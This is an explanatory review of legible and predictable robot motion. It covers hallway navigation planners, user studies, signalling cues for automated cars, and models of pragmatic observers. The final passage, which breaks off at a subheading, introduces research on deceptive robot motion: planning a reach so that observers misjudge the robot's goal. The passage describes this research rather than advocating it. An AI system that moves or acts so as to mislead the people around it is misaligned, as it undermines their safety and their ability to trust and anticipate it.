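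Otherwise, predictable motion is usually enough. It is shorter than legible motion, and its goal is already clear when the possible goals are far apart or only one remains. Dragan and colleagues recommend it for close work in which people don't need to infer the goal but would dislike being surprised. They suggest that functional motion may be enough for repetitive factory jobs with fixed, separate roles. If the arm's path makes people uneasy, Howell's results suggest moving its work out of their space before changing the shape of its motion.

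## What should a robot or a car make clear to people who are moving too?

In the tea task, people needed to know which cup HERB was reaching for because it told them which ingredients to collect. Someone who meets a robot in a corridor needs to know which side it will pass on, and rarely cares whether it is going to the lift or the storeroom. They need to know soon, because they will pass each other within seconds. They also influence which side the robot takes, since it may change course when they do.

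Early mobile robots ignored most of this. *Core Challenges of Social Robot Navigation* (Mavrogiannis, Baldini and colleagues, 2021) describes two museum guides, RHINO (Bonn, 1997) and MINERVA (Washington, 1998), that handled thousands of tour requests but treated visitors as obstacles that never react. Such robots tend to block people's way. They can also get caught in a "reciprocal dance", in which the robot mispredicts where a person is going and makes a surprising move, the person reacts unpredictably, and the two sway back and forth. Later planners predicted people's movements and allowed for error, but treated each person separately. In a crowd, the uncertainty could grow until the planner found no safe path even though one existed, and the robot stopped. Trautman and colleagues called this the freezing robot problem and pointed out that a robot can avoid it by expecting people to cooperate.

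Cooperation is easier when each side can tell what the other is about to do. Bastarache, Nielsen and Smith (2023) note in *On Legible and Predictable Robot Navigation in Multi-Agent Environments* that people use each other's gaze and head movements to avoid collisions. Most mobile robots give no such cues, so their path and speed have to show what they will do next.

### Where the robot is going and how it will pass

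A moving robot can show people where it is going or which side it will pass them on. Most planners for legible navigation have made the robot show its destination, following the work on robot arms. In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026) argue that showing the destination is the wrong choice for a corridor, and the observer model from the two-bottle example shows why.

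If a robot leaves one end of a corridor and drives down the middle, the candidate goals are the two ends. After one metre, continuing to the far end involves no detour, but turning back would mean a detour of two metres. If the model scores paths by their length in metres, it already gives the far end a probability of 0.88, which rises to 0.98 after two metres. Driving straight is enough to make the destination clear, so destination legibility coincides with predictable motion in a corridor, as Goyal and colleagues point out.

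Now suppose the candidate goals are two points at the far end of the corridor, half a metre to either side of the centre line, representing passing on the left and passing on the right. The robot is always equally far from both, so each keeps a probability of 0.5 all the way down the corridor. An observer can therefore infer the robot's destination from this path almost at once, but not which side it will pass on.

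Bastarache and colleagues represent the encounter more directly. They draw a line through the oncoming person, at right angles to the robot's route to its destination, and divide it into three candidate goals that move with the person: passing on the left, passing on the right and colliding. Including collision allows for a modelled observer who suspects that the robot won't move aside.

A robot arm can keep exaggerating its motion towards a bottle because the bottle stays where it is, but when a robot passes a person, the side it chose may stop being the right one halfway through the encounter. If the robot has started to its right and the person steps the same way, continuing to signal "right" makes the robot's intention very clear but worsens the conflict. But a robot that switches sides at every small movement will end up in the reciprocal dance. A planner therefore has to decide when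 to adapt to the person and when to hold its course.

### Committing to a side with angular momentum

One answer, proposed by Mavrogiannis, Thomason and Knepper in *Social Momentum* (2018), is a planner that uses people's recent motion to estimate how they are trying to avoid each other, then picks an action that reinforces what they expect. It does this with angular momentum, which measures how strongly something is turning around a point. When two people pass each other, they briefly turn around the point midway between them, clockwise or anticlockwise depending on which side they pass on. The sign of their angular momentum therefore gives the passing side, and its size measures how definite that side is.

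For a robot and a person treated as equally heavy, the angular momentum about that midpoint is proportional to

L = x · v_y − y · v_x

where (x, y) is the person's position relative to the robot and (v_x, v_y) is their velocity relative to the robot. The following numbers are an illustration. The robot drives forward at 0.33 metres per second, and a person four metres straight ahead walks towards it at 1.1. If neither moves sideways, L is zero. The table shows what happens when they do. The last column is the gap between their centres at the closest point if both keep going as they are, which equals the size of L divided by their relative speed.

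| Robot moves sideways | Person moves sideways | L | Predicted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | Not at all | 0 | 0 m |
| 0.1 m/s to its right | Not at all | +0.4 | 0.28 m |
| 0.1 m/s to its right | 0.2 m/s to their own right | +1.2 | 0.82 m |
| 0.1 m/s to its right | 0.2 m/s to their own left | −0.4 | 0.28 m |
| 0.1 m/s to its left | 0.2 m/s to their own left | −1.2 | 0.82 m |

In the third row, both keep right and their efforts add up. In the fourth, they have stepped towards the same side of the corridor. The person is moving faster, so L is negative, and the robot's step to the right cancels only part of the person's effort. A planner that rewards increasing the magnitude of L while keeping its sign will send the robot left, as in the last row. The robot follows the person's lead while the side is still undecided, then makes that side increasingly definite.

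When L is exactly zero, the rule doesn't determine a side, because either side would increase the size of L equally. Something else, such as a small random movement, has to break the tie.

In simulations, Social Momentum produced less entangled robot paths than common collision-avoidance methods did. A user study suggested that observers find less entangled paths easier to interpret. However, the people in that study were only watching, and someone walking towards the robot has less time to interpret its path while doing more themselves.

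### Five ways to drive down a hallway

Goyal and colleagues tested 45 people walking back and forth in a hallway 2 metres wide and 5.8 metres long, built from room dividers. The participants played factory inspectors and put stickers on a pad at each end, while a Stretch 2 robot always drove the opposite way and met them head-on. Each participant did one trial of about 80 seconds with each of five controllers, in an order that varied from person to person.

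All five controllers used model predictive control, in which the robot repeatedly plans the next few seconds (here three), carries out the beginning of the plan and plans again. They differed in what the robot tried to show:

- **No legibility** only avoided collisions and made progress towards the end of the hallway.
- **Destination legibility** also rewarded motion that showed which end the robot was heading for.
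- **Fixed passing side** rewarded motion towards a point to the left or right of the far end. The team chose the side at random, and the robot kept to it throughout the encounter.
- **Adaptive passing side** used the same points, but the robot watched the person and chose the side they seemed less likely to take.
- **Social Momentum** rewarded angular momentum in the direction that was already emerging.

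People rated the robot's competence and their discomfort from 1 to 9. The last two columns come from measures that the team added afterwards.

| Controller | Competence | Discomfort | Conflict-resolution time | Robot's share of avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Momentum | 5.75 | 2.52 | 1.63 s | 23% |
| Adaptive passing side | 5.66 | 2.30 | 1.16 s | 19% |
| Fixed passing side | 5.05 | 2.95 | 1.22 s | 18% |
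| No legibility | 5.05 | 2.53 | 0.28 s | 14% |
| Destination legibility | 4.62 | 3.09 | 0.08 s | 9% |

People rated the two adaptive methods significantly more competent than the other three. They felt significantly less discomfort with the adaptive passing side than with the fixed side or destination legibility, but no legible method significantly reduced discomfort compared with no legibility.

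People's average acceleration, a measure of how much they had to speed up and slow down, was significantly lower with all three passing-side methods than with no legibility, and it was highest with destination legibility. People found destination legibility more mentally demanding, physically demanding and frustrating than either adaptive method. They also found the robot without legibility more mentally demanding and frustrating than the one with the adaptive passing side. The controllers made no significant difference to how much unnecessary turning people did, or to their ratings of effort, time pressure and their own performance.

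Destination legibility probably did badly because it rewarded the robot for staying on the straight line to the end of the hallway, and the oncoming person was on that line. One participant said the robot "ignored my location". The robot did an even smaller share of the avoiding than the robot with no legibility, so in this hallway showing the wrong intent was at least as bad as showing none.

One rating did not follow this pattern. People agreed equally that they could quickly and accurately tell "where the robot wants to go", whichever controller they had met. This seems to count against the idea that some of the robots were more legible, but the question may have been too easy to separate the controllers, because the robot was always going to the other end of the hallway. The question was also about the robot's destination, while the better controllers were designed to show the passing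 side. Asking people when they knew which side to take would have been a fairer test.

### Was it the signal or the extra room?

Because that rating showed no difference, Goyal and colleagues looked for signs of early understanding in people's movements. At each moment, they calculated how close the robot and the person would come if both kept their current speed and direction. Conflict-resolution time runs from when this predicted gap rises above 0.8 metres and stays there to when the two are actually closest. With Social Momentum it was 1.63 seconds. At the robot's top speed and people's average walking speed, the two would have been roughly 2.3 metres apart at the start of that interval.

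The team treats a longer time as a sign that people worked out the robot's passing side earlier. But the time measures when the paths became safely separated, and a robot can separate them by moving aside even if the person hasn't worked out which side it will take. The hallway is narrow enough that if the robot stays in the middle and the person is about half a metre wide, their centres can't be more than about 0.75 metres apart, so they can reach the 0.8-metre threshold only if the robot makes room. The ranking of the controllers stayed the same when the team tried thresholds from 0.6 to 1.0 metres, so it doesn't depend entirely on the choice of threshold.

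The measure also gives Social Momentum an advantage. The predicted gap is the size of the angular momentum divided by the relative speed, as in the earlier illustration, and this controller maximizes angular momentum. Its lead over the other passing-side methods is therefore weaker evidence of better understanding than its competence rating, which doesn't depend on the formula.

The adaptive controllers might also have helped because they were polite. They let people walk where they already wanted to, which would be pleasant even if nobody noticed a signal. The fixed passing side helps to separate politeness from legibility, because the robot chose its side without considering the person. People still walked more smoothly than they did with no legibility, so that benefit didn't come from accommodating their preferences. But they didn't rate the fixed-side robot as more competent, and some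 found it "aimless" or said it "didn't adapt to my walking style".

Following a local custom doesn't fully explain the benefit either. Overall, the robot and the person passed each other on the customary side in 69% of encounters. The figure was higher with destination legibility (81%) and no legibility (76%), where people mostly had to choose the side themselves, yet these two controllers did worst in several respects. The robot with a fixed passing side broke the custom about half the time but still did better on the movement measures.

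When the robot moved to a fixed side, it both signalled early and made room, so the result does not separate the two effects. Testing a robot that moved just as far to the side, but later, would help to distinguish them. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that clear motion may also resolve the conflict and give the person space, which makes these effects hard to separate.

The results may also depend on the experiment's conditions. The robot's top speed was 0.33 metres per second, about a third of walking pace. A faster robot would leave people less time to respond to a signal, which might make an early signal more useful. The experiment only tested head-on encounters with one robot. The participants came from a university, were 22 years old on average and were fairly familiar with robotics.

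### When the pedestrian is not paying attention

Legible motion works only if someone sees it, but many people in corridors are looking at their phones. Goyal and colleagues account for this in the observer model with a parameter λ, which divides the cost differences before the model turns them into probabilities. A larger λ represents a less attentive person, who needs a larger cost difference to be convinced.

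Suppose the robot in the earlier corridor has gone two metres along the 5.8-metre hallway and moved 0.4 metres to the right. It is then 3.80 metres from the right-hand point and 3.91 from the left-hand one. With λ = 0.05, the model gives the right side a probability of 0.89. This falls to 0.63 with λ = 0.2 and to 0.53 with λ = 1. The robot would have to exaggerate its motion much more to convince the inattentive observer, and the hallway may not have room for that.

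In the second study, 45 new participants did the same sticker task while listening to a spoken passage through earbuds and answering multiple-choice questions about it on a phone. Each did one trial with the adaptive passing side, one with Social Momentum and one with no legibility. For comparison, the team reused the first study's data for these three controllers.

The distraction worked, since people rated the task about twice as mentally demanding (8.58 against 4.14 on a 21-point scale) and walked more slowly (0.96 metres per second instead of 1.11). 91% answered every question correctly, so they evidently took the listening task seriously.

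When people were distracted, their ratings no longer differed significantly between the controllers, but their movements still did. Average acceleration was significantly lower with Social Momentum than with no legibility. The adaptive passing side fell in between and did not differ significantly from no legibility. Conflict-resolution time was 2.35 seconds with Social Momentum, 1.78 with the adaptive passing side and 0.81 with no legibility, and all three differed significantly from one another. The robot's share of the avoidance was 24%, 23% and 20%, in the same order.

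These times are longer than in the first study. The time for Social Momentum rose by 44%, but covering the same distance at the slower walking pace would take about 12% longer, so slower walking explains only part of the increase. The earlier doubts about the measure apply here too, perhaps more strongly, because a distracted person may benefit from a robot that gets out of the way even if they never infer its intention.

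Goyal and colleagues suggest that distracted people may respond to the robot's motion without consciously noticing it. This would explain why they walked more smoothly around the legible robots but did not rate them more highly. In their study, distracted people's ratings also varied less, as though they had judged every version of the robot "fine". Someone concentrating on a listening test may not remember enough to compare three versions.

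The paper's title says that distraction modulates the effects of legible motion, but the results don't support a claim that strong. The team expected legible motion to help more when people were distracted, but statistical tests found no evidence that distraction changed the effect of any controller on any measure. People rated the adaptive methods as more competent in only one of the two studies, but that doesn't show that the effect changed. It is safer to conclude that some of the benefit to people's movement remains when they are distracted, and that the data are too imprecise to show whether the benefit to their impressions does too.

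An exploratory analysis suggests that fast walkers benefit most. Among distracted people, the advantage in average acceleration of Social Momentum over no legibility grew from 0.12 m/s² at slower walking speeds to 0.25 m/s² at faster ones. Among attentive people, the advantage was significant only at faster speeds (0.17 m/s²). The overall test for an interaction with speed was not significant, so this is a hypothesis for a later experiment to test.

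### Deciding early and sharing the effort

Several other planners have the robot turn early and firmly to show which side it will pass on. They don't calculate what an observer believes, and are based on the assumption that such a turn will be clear enough.

Cathcart, Santos and colleagues (2022), in *Proactive Opinion-Driven Robot Navigation around Human Movers*, concentrate on breaking the tie when a person walks straight at the robot. Their robot keeps a number z, called its opinion, which is positive when it favours passing on the left and negative when it favours the right. The opinion changes over time according to

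dz/dt = −d · z + u · tanh(α · z + γ · h + b)

h reflects the person's walking direction, b is any bias the designer builds in, and u is the robot's "attention", which rises as the person gets closer. The constant d sets how fast an opinion fades, α sets how strongly it responds to itself, and γ sets how strongly it responds to the person. The tanh function keeps the influence between −1 and 1.

If the person gives no hint and the robot has no bias, h and b are zero, and for small z the equation is roughly dz/dt = (α · u − d) · z. While u is below d/α, a slight preference fades and the robot drives straight on. Once u passes d/α, even a slight preference grows until the robot has firmly chosen a side. In one of the team's simulations, d and α are both 0.1, so the switch happens at u = 1. At u = 2, the opinion would settle near +19 or −19, depending on chance.

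This gives Cathcart and colleagues a mathematical guarantee that the robot will not stay undecided, even if the person never reacts to it. It does not guarantee that the person will understand the robot's choice. A separate parameter sets how far the robot turns away from its direct route, and the team tested it at 45 and 30 degrees. A wider turn gives the person more room but makes the trip longer, which the team describes as a trade-off between reliability and efficiency. *Socially-Aware Opinion-Based Navigation with Oval Limit Cycles* (2024) uses the same equation to choose a passing side in another navigation method.

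Cathcart's robot also holds its course once it has committed, so if it is already moving strongly to the right, a mild reason to prefer the left doesn't make it switch. This protects against the reciprocal dance, whereas Social Momentum tries to avoid the dance by going along with whichever passing side is emerging.

Geldenbott and Leung (2024), in *Legible and Proactive Robot Planning for Prosocial Human-Robot Interactions*, make a robot turn early with a small change to an ordinary planner. They multiply the cost at each step t by μ^t, where the markup μ is slightly above 1, so later costs count for more, whereas planners often discount them. With μ = 1.1, the cost of the same turn is about 2.6 times as high if the robot delays it by ten steps. Since the robot will have to turn anyway, it turns now, and the person can see which side it has chosen.

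Turning early could mean that the robot ends up doing all the work of avoiding people, so they add an inconvenience budget:

(cost of the planned path − cost of the ideal path) / cost of the ideal path ≤ β

The ideal path is the one the robot would take if nobody else were there. If cost is measured by path length, a robot with a 10-metre ideal path and a β of 0.1 may travel at most 11 metres in total when avoiding someone. The formula resembles the trust region for robot arms, but it is meant to stop the robot from giving way so much that it swerves sharply or makes no progress.

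The budget assumes that the person will do their share to avoid a collision. This is often reasonable, since people in the hallway study did most of the avoiding with every controller, but a person who is distracted or can't easily step aside may not do their share. Geldenbott and Leung treat collision avoidance as a heavily weighted goal rather than an absolute constraint, and suggest adding a separate safety filter for extra protection.

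A robot that signals all the time can be clumsy. Bastarache and colleagues therefore adjust the balance between legible and predictable motion to how ambiguous the encounter is. The robot compares the probabilities an observer would assign to it passing on the left and on the right. In their simulations, it focuses almost entirely on legibility when the probabilities are equal, gives legibility and predictability equal weight when the gap between them is 0.24, and moves purely predictably once the gap reaches 0.5. The designer can also give the customary side a higher starting probability.

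They compared this planner with Social Momentum and other methods in five simulated encounters with an agent that ignored the robot. When the two were on a collision course, the robot showed early which side it would pass on under both their planner and Social Momentum. When they weren't, the robot drove straight to its destination under their planner but made needless detours under the others. As with a robot arm, exaggeration seems worthwhile only when the encounter is ambiguous.

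### When the destination does matter

Two customers waiting for drinks at neighbouring tables may both want to know which of them a robot waiter is coming to, but neither needs to get past it.

*Legibot* (Amirian, Abrini and Chetouani, 2024) presents a planner for this case. The robot works out the path it would take to each person it can see. It then looks for a path whose direction at each moment is close to that of the path to its real target and different from those of the other paths. The planner measures similarity by the cosine of the angle between directions, which is 1 if they match and 0 if they are at right angles. It plans only a short stretch ahead, so it can replan when people move.

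Suppose the target is straight ahead and the other customer is 30 degrees to the right. Driving straight gives a similarity of 1 to the path toward the target and 0.87 to the path toward the other customer, a lead of 0.13. Turning 20 degrees to the left changes these to 0.94 and 0.64, a lead of 0.30. But if the robot maximized only this lead, it would turn 75 degrees to the left, almost sideways to its target. As with the robot arm, the measure needs a limit, so Legibot adds the ordinary cost of the path, including distance to the goal and obstacles.

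It also ignores any part of the path that the target customer can't see. It estimates which way the customer's head is facing, assumes a 120-degree field of view, and adds a penalty for driving outside it. This builds on the planner by Taylor, Mamantov and Admoni. Amirian and colleagues note that tailoring a path to one observer can help that person but may make the goal less clear to others, which is a problem in a full restaurant.

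In *Goal-Expressive Movement for Social Navigation*, a thesis on where and when robots should move legibly, Taylor (2024) points out that motion is a useful signal in loud places or where people are busy with something else. Goyal and colleagues note that her tests of visibility and timing relied mainly on simulations and stationary observers. Stationary observers are reasonable stand-ins for seated customers, but not for people who have to get past the robot.

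### Cars that show whether they will yield

A pedestrian at the kerb mainly needs to know whether an approaching car will yield or drive on. The car's destination is usually irrelevant. An automated car may have nobody at the wheel to nod or wave, so designers have to rely more on its motion to show what it will do. They can use its speed, its position in the lane and the tilt of its body.

Early braking is the simplest signal. With a fairly firm deceleration of 3 m/s², a car travelling at 50 km/h can start braking as late as 32 metres from the crossing. With half that deceleration, it has to start 64 metres away, and by the 32-metre point it has already slowed to 35 km/h, so the pedestrian can clearly distinguish it from a car that isn't going to stop. The gentle stop takes about 2.3 seconds longer over the same stretch of road, but the car may recover some of this time if the pedestrian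 crosses early enough for it to keep rolling.

Early braking still leaves some doubt about whether a car will yield. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of cars that will yield slow early, and so do 10% of those that won't, perhaps because they are about to turn. A pedestrian who first thought the car equally likely to yield or not should raise the probability of yielding to 89% after seeing it slow early. That is enough for choosing a side in a corridor, where a wrong guess means an awkward step, but a sensible pedestrian will wait for more evidence before walking in front of a car.

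A sideways offset works best as a signal when two vehicles need the same space. If parked cars leave room for only one vehicle, an automated car can pull in towards the kerb to show an oncoming driver that it will wait, or move towards the middle to show that it plans to go first. As with the passing-side signal in a corridor, the movement itself frees or takes up the space. The same offset is ambiguous to a pedestrian, because a car that moves away from the kerb might be giving them space to stand while it drives past or making room for them to step out.

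The third signal copies a side effect of braking. When a car brakes, its weight shifts forwards and its nose dips. An active suspension could make the dip larger or start it sooner, so that the pedestrian notices gentle braking from further away. Unlike braking early, this artificial dip needn't delay the car. But for the same reason, a car could dip its nose without slowing down, so the pedestrian would have to look at its speed to know whether it was really braking.

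The hallway results can't show which of these signals works on a road, but they suggest that asking pedestrians whether a car seemed clear would not be enough, because ratings and behaviour diverged when people were distracted. An experiment would also have to record when pedestrians decide to cross and how often they step out in front of a car that isn't stopping, and test whether they respond to the signal itself or only to the larger gap that early braking gives them.

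## What changes when people know that the robot is signalling?

The standard planner for legible motion, as Dragan and colleagues describe it, assumes an observer who believes that the robot is simply being efficient, and departs from efficiency to exploit that belief. When the hand swings out to the right, the modelled observer considers only which bottle would make the swing least wasteful. The model omits the real explanation, that the robot swung out to be understood.

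In the earlier example, the model treated a robot reaching for the right-hand bottle as a third as likely to take the exaggerated path as the direct one. But a robot that plans for legibility takes the exaggerated path every time. After a hundred such reaches, the modelled observer would still expect the next one to be direct. A real person would probably have noticed the habit, or realised that the robot was moving that way for their benefit. They might then interpret all its movements differently, including the direct ones.

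### The same reasoning in conversation

When a friend says she ate some of the pizza in the fridge, you assume there is some left. Her statement would be literally true if she had eaten it all, but then you would expect her to say "all". *Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to explain, step by step, how people communicate through actions.

The model starts with an actor who pursues a goal and ignores anyone watching. A literal observer assumes every actor is like this and infers the goal accordingly. A signaller knows how the literal observer reasons and picks the action that will lead that observer to the right goal. A pragmatic observer knows the signaller does this and takes it into account. This could go on forever, but Ho and colleagues note that such models usually predict people well after only a few steps.

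In these terms, Dragan and Srinivasa's observer model is a literal observer, and their legible planner is a signaller. The planner does not account for pragmatic observers, who have worked out that the robot is signalling.

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, give a rule for the signaller:

P(action | goal) ∝ P_literal(goal | action)^α

P_literal is the literal observer's belief in the goal after seeing the action. The exponent α sets how strongly the signaller favours the clearest action. If one action makes the literal observer twice as confident in the goal as another does, the signaller is twice as likely to choose it when α is 1, and sixteen times as likely when α is 4.

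### Three goals and one early move

In this example, a robot is about to reach for one of three objects, on the left, in the middle or on the right, and the observer considers them equally likely. The observer sees the hand's first move, which is left, centre or right. The table gives illustrative numbers for how often a purely efficient robot would make each move, and how often a signaller with α = 4 would.

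| Goal | Efficient robot: left / centre / right | Signaller: left / centre / right |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 25% / 70% / 5% | 96.7% / 3.2% / 0.2% |
| Middle | 5% / 90% / 5% | 1.7% / 96.6% / 1.7% |
| Right | 5% / 70% / 25% | 0.2% / 3.2% / 96.7% |

A literal observer uses only the efficient robot's percentages. A centre move is common whatever the goal, so after seeing one, this observer gives the middle object a probability of 90/(70 + 90 + 70), or 39%, and the other two 30% each. After a move to the right, the observer gives the right-hand object 25/(5 + 5 + 25), or 71%.

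The signaller's percentages follow from these beliefs. If the goal is the right-hand object, the literal observer would give it a probability of 0.143 after a left move, 0.304 after a centre move and 0.714 after a right move. Raising these to the fourth power gives 0.0004, 0.0086 and 0.2603. Dividing each result by their total gives the last row of the table.

A pragmatic observer uses the signaller's percentages instead. After a centre move, this observer gives the middle object a probability of 96.6/(3.2 + 96.6 + 3.2), or 94%. The hand has moved as before, but the observer now reasons that a robot going for either outer object would almost certainly have swung towards it. The lack of exaggeration is now informative, just as "some" is informative when the speaker could have said "all". After the outward move, the observer gives the right-hand object 98%, which is also higher than before.

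The centre move reveals more when the robot signals more consistently. The pragmatic observer would give the middle object a probability of only 52% with α = 1, and 73% with α = 2.

The pragmatic observer can also be badly wrong if the robot moves efficiently without signalling. Such a robot begins most of its reaches for the right-hand object with a centre move. After each centre move, the observer is 94% sure that the robot is going for the middle object, but 61% of the time it is going for another one. A robot that has taught people to expect signals therefore has to keep giving them. If it swings out on most reaches but goes straight on a few, perhaps because its planner ran out of time, the straight reaches may mislead people who would previously have found them only ambiguous.

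### How people show a task instead of just doing it

In 2016, Ho and colleagues tested whether people signal as their rule predicts. They recruited 60 people online and analysed data from 59. Each person moved around a small grid with three possible goals. Some earned a bonus for reaching the right goal. The others earned a bonus based on how well a partner did after watching their moves without knowing the goal.

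One goal lay above and to the right of the start. People could reach it by going right and then up, but the moves to the right were also consistent with heading to a second goal. Going up first made the destination clearer. People who were demonstrating for a partner took the clearer kind of path an average of 1.82 times per goal, in up to three rounds, compared with 1.05 for people who were just doing the task (p < .001). They did this even though the partner would eventually see which goal they reached.

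On the way to the second goal, people who were showing also changed direction more than once in an average of 0.83 rounds, against 0.26 for the others, although the model had predicted no difference. Ho and colleagues suggest that the swerving path was meant to look as though it led directly to that goal. So the path people choose as a clear signal can differ from the one the model predicts.

The second experiment was about preferences rather than destinations. The grid had orange, purple and cyan tiles, and each colour was either safe or lost the player two points when stepped on. People who were just doing the task took an efficient route, while those demonstrating it moved back and forth between several safe colours so that a watcher could see which tiles they were willing to use. The demonstrators revisited squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for people just doing the task.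 Both groups won about the same number of points, so the detours added moves but had little effect on the score.

Ho and colleagues then gave the recorded paths to a standard program that infers what an actor is trying to achieve. The program is a literal observer, because it assumes that the actor is just doing the task. It still learned the safe colours better from people who were showing them than from people who were just doing the task. Signals of this kind can therefore work on an observer who doesn't suspect them, as the legible planner assumes.

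The 2016 rule has a weakness in that it takes little account of effort. In *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2018), the signaller gets a reward for each move that combines both concerns:

reward for showing = ordinary reward + κ · (rise in the observer's belief in the true task)

A signaller with κ = 0 just does the task. As κ grows, the signaller accepts larger losses to be understood, so κ limits exaggeration much as the cap on a legible path's cost does.

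A later experiment, in the 2020 paper, shows people exploiting the efficiency assumption directly. Eighty people crossed a grid on which green tiles could make them jump over the next square. In some rounds the tiles were "strong" and the jumps usually worked, while in others they were "weak" and the jumps usually failed. Landing on a red square cost ten points. People who had to show a partner which kind of tile they were using jumped more often than the rest, and a larger share of their jumps risked landing on red.

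Extra jumps help any watcher who counts how often jumps succeed. A watcher can learn more from risky jumps, because someone who wants to avoid red squares would jump towards one only if they expected the jump to work. This inference works only if the watcher assumes that the jumper is trying to protect their points. Ho and colleagues compared two models, one in which the signaller plans for a watcher who infers intentions and one in which the signaller plans for a watcher who only counts outcomes. Only the first predicted the additional risky jumps.

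### Signals between people who share a task

People also signal with ordinary reaching movements, which grid tasks leave out. Pezzulo, Donnarumma and Dindo (2013), in *Human Sensorimotor Communication*, analyse data from another team's experiment in which two people had to grasp a bottle-shaped object at the same moment. Only the leader knew whether they should grasp the top or the bottom. Compared with reaches that needed no signal, leaders moved their hand along a higher path when the target was the top and a lower path when it was the bottom. The review *Joint Action* describes leaders changing their wrist height and how wide they opened their hand for the same purpose. Kebüde and colleagues, by contrast, had found little exaggeration of the path and more use of grip and timing, so people evidently choose different signals for different tasks.

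Pezzulo and colleagues explain the leaders' behaviour as a trade-off between avoiding awkward movements and being understood. Their model fitted the leaders' reaches far better when it included signalling, and best when the amount of signalling changed during the reach. They suggest that leaders may stop signalling once the partner has understood. But the model could adjust the amount of signalling at every moment, which makes a close fit easier. The exaggeration might also have faded because the leaders had to grasp accurately.

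In a simulation with three targets, the right signal depended on what the partner was unsure about. A leftward reach needed a larger and longer deviation to distinguish it from a central reach than from a rightward one. A signaller who expects the partner to confuse left with right, when the partner is actually unsure between left and centre, would therefore stop exaggerating too soon.

Their theory doesn't require the partner to notice the signal, but they point out that the partner could detect it by asking whether the movement looks more like an ordinary reach or a signalling one. In the three-goal illustration, suppose the observer starts out thinking that the robot is as likely to be efficient as to be a signaller. One outward move raises the probability that it is a signaller to 74%, and outward moves in two separate reaches raise it to 89%. An observer who reasons this way could work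 out that the robot is signalling without being told.

Until then, the observer has to allow for both possibilities. After a single centre move, the undecided observer would give the middle object a probability of 56%, between the literal observer's 39% and the pragmatic observer's 94%.

### Does knowing about the signal help?

In experiments with adults, knowing about the signal has made only a small difference, although the illustration suggests it should make a large one. Ho and colleagues took the 464 recorded paths from the coloured-tile experiment and showed them to new people, who each watched one path and judged which colours were safe. They told some of these observers that the person moving knew about them and was trying to show them the safe colours, and told the others nothing about this.

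Watching someone who really was showing the task multiplied the odds of a correct judgment by about 1.5. Being told that the person was showing it multiplied the odds by 1.14, an effect that was only just statistically significant. If 75% of judgments would otherwise have been correct, the first effect would raise that to about 82% and the second to about 77%.

Observers' confidence rose by 3.3 points on a 100-point scale when the person was really showing the task, and by 3.6 points when observers were told that the person was showing it. The instruction increased confidence about as much as a real signal did, but improved accuracy much less. It was false for half of the paths, because the people who made them had not been signalling. Ho and colleagues found no significant sign that the instruction had a different effect for those paths, so they didn't observe the kind of serious misreading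 that is possible in the three-goal illustration.

With the jumping tiles, the instruction had no detectable effect on accuracy (p = .90), although the odds of a correct answer more than doubled when the demonstrator really was showing. Ho and colleagues suggest that observers had little to gain from the instruction because they were choosing between only two possibilities.

Studies of children show a clearer effect. Ho and colleagues discuss an experiment by Butler and Markman in which children saw paper clips stick to a magnetic block. An adult either dropped the block on the clips and said "Oops!", placed it on them without comment, or told the child to watch before placing it. The children then got similar blocks that weren't magnetic. Four-year-olds kept trying to pick up paper clips with these blocks for longer if the adult had told them to watch. Three-year-olds showed no such difference.

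In a study by Király and colleagues, infants watched an adult switch on a light by touching it with her head. When she had first got the infants' attention, they copied the head movement more often if her hands had been free than if she had been holding a blanket around herself. When she hadn't got their attention first, the researchers detected no difference. Ho and colleagues explain this as pragmatic reasoning. An adult with free hands could have used them, so infants can learn something from her choice to use her head, whereas an adult whose hands are full has no such choice.

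A similar qualification should apply to a robot that goes straight when people expect it to swing out. If a wall blocks the outward path, observers who see the wall have a reason to ignore the missing signal, but those who don't see it may conclude that the robot is going for the middle object.

### Getting used to how a robot moves

People may also learn a robot's habits without thinking about signals. In *Familiarization to Robot Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa tested how well people learn to expect the movements of HERB, the robot from the tea task. Twenty-five people watched videos of HERB reaching for a bottle in 13 positions on a table and tried to learn how it moved. Before and after the videos, they imagined HERB's reach in six situations, watched three possible reaches for each, and picked the one that matched what they expected. They were not told which answers were right.

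HERB's motion minimised a standard cost function that combined efficiency with distance from obstacles. People picked the actual reach 62% of the time before the training and 77% afterwards. They did best in situations they had seen during training (84%). They didn't improve for two bottle positions that the training had left out, both at the edge of the table.

The team repeated the study with a less natural motion, in which HERB moved its shoulder more and its wrist less than a person would. Accuracy rose from 34%, close to guessing, to only 48%. When the more natural reach was among the candidates, more people chose it (48%) than the motion they had just studied (43%). Accuracy did not improve when people saw 21 or 29 examples instead of 13, and it was lowest with 29. People can therefore adjust their expectations to a robot, but in this study their original idea of a sensible reach still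 strongly influenced them.

Sixteen other people then stood beside the real robot, as close as they could while feeling sure that its arm would not hit them during a reach. After watching the training videos, they stood about 19 centimetres closer. Eight of the 16 were now too close for the reach that HERB would actually make. The published test statistic corresponds to three people being too close before the videos, and the increase was not quite significant (p = .059).

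Dragan and Srinivasa call this over-trust and suggest that less predictable motion might sometimes be safer. More specifically, the training seems to have improved people's estimates but removed the caution that had protected them from their errors. After the training, people's average position almost exactly matched the closest safe one. If people estimate the limit correctly on average but leave no margin, roughly half of them will stand too close. The study had no comparison group that stood beside HERB twice without watching the videos, so some people may have moved closer simply because nothing had gone wrong the first time.

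This study did not test whether legible motion becomes predictable with experience, because HERB never exaggerated its reaches. The tea study used legible motion, but each person saw it in only one run of four orders. People tended to say it was the reach they expected, but rationalization may explain why.

A direct test would show people many legible reaches and then ask them to draw the next one before it happened. It should also include some direct reaches among three objects, since people who have come to expect signals should take these as reaches for the middle one. Rearranging the objects would help show what people had learned. Someone who has only memorised that the hand swings to the right will expect the same swing again, while someone who understands why it swings will expect it to move away from whichever object it might otherwise seem to be reaching for.

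## How does the same method produce deceptive motion?

People who have come to expect signals from a robot can misread a reach that doesn't contain one, and a robot can also plan a reach so that they misread it. Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2015), in *Deceptive robot motion*, define deceptive motion as motion that tricks an observer into believing that the robot is not moving towards its actual goal. They produced it with the same observer model used for legible motion, but had the planner make the robot's goal harder to infer instead of easier.

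### One change of sign

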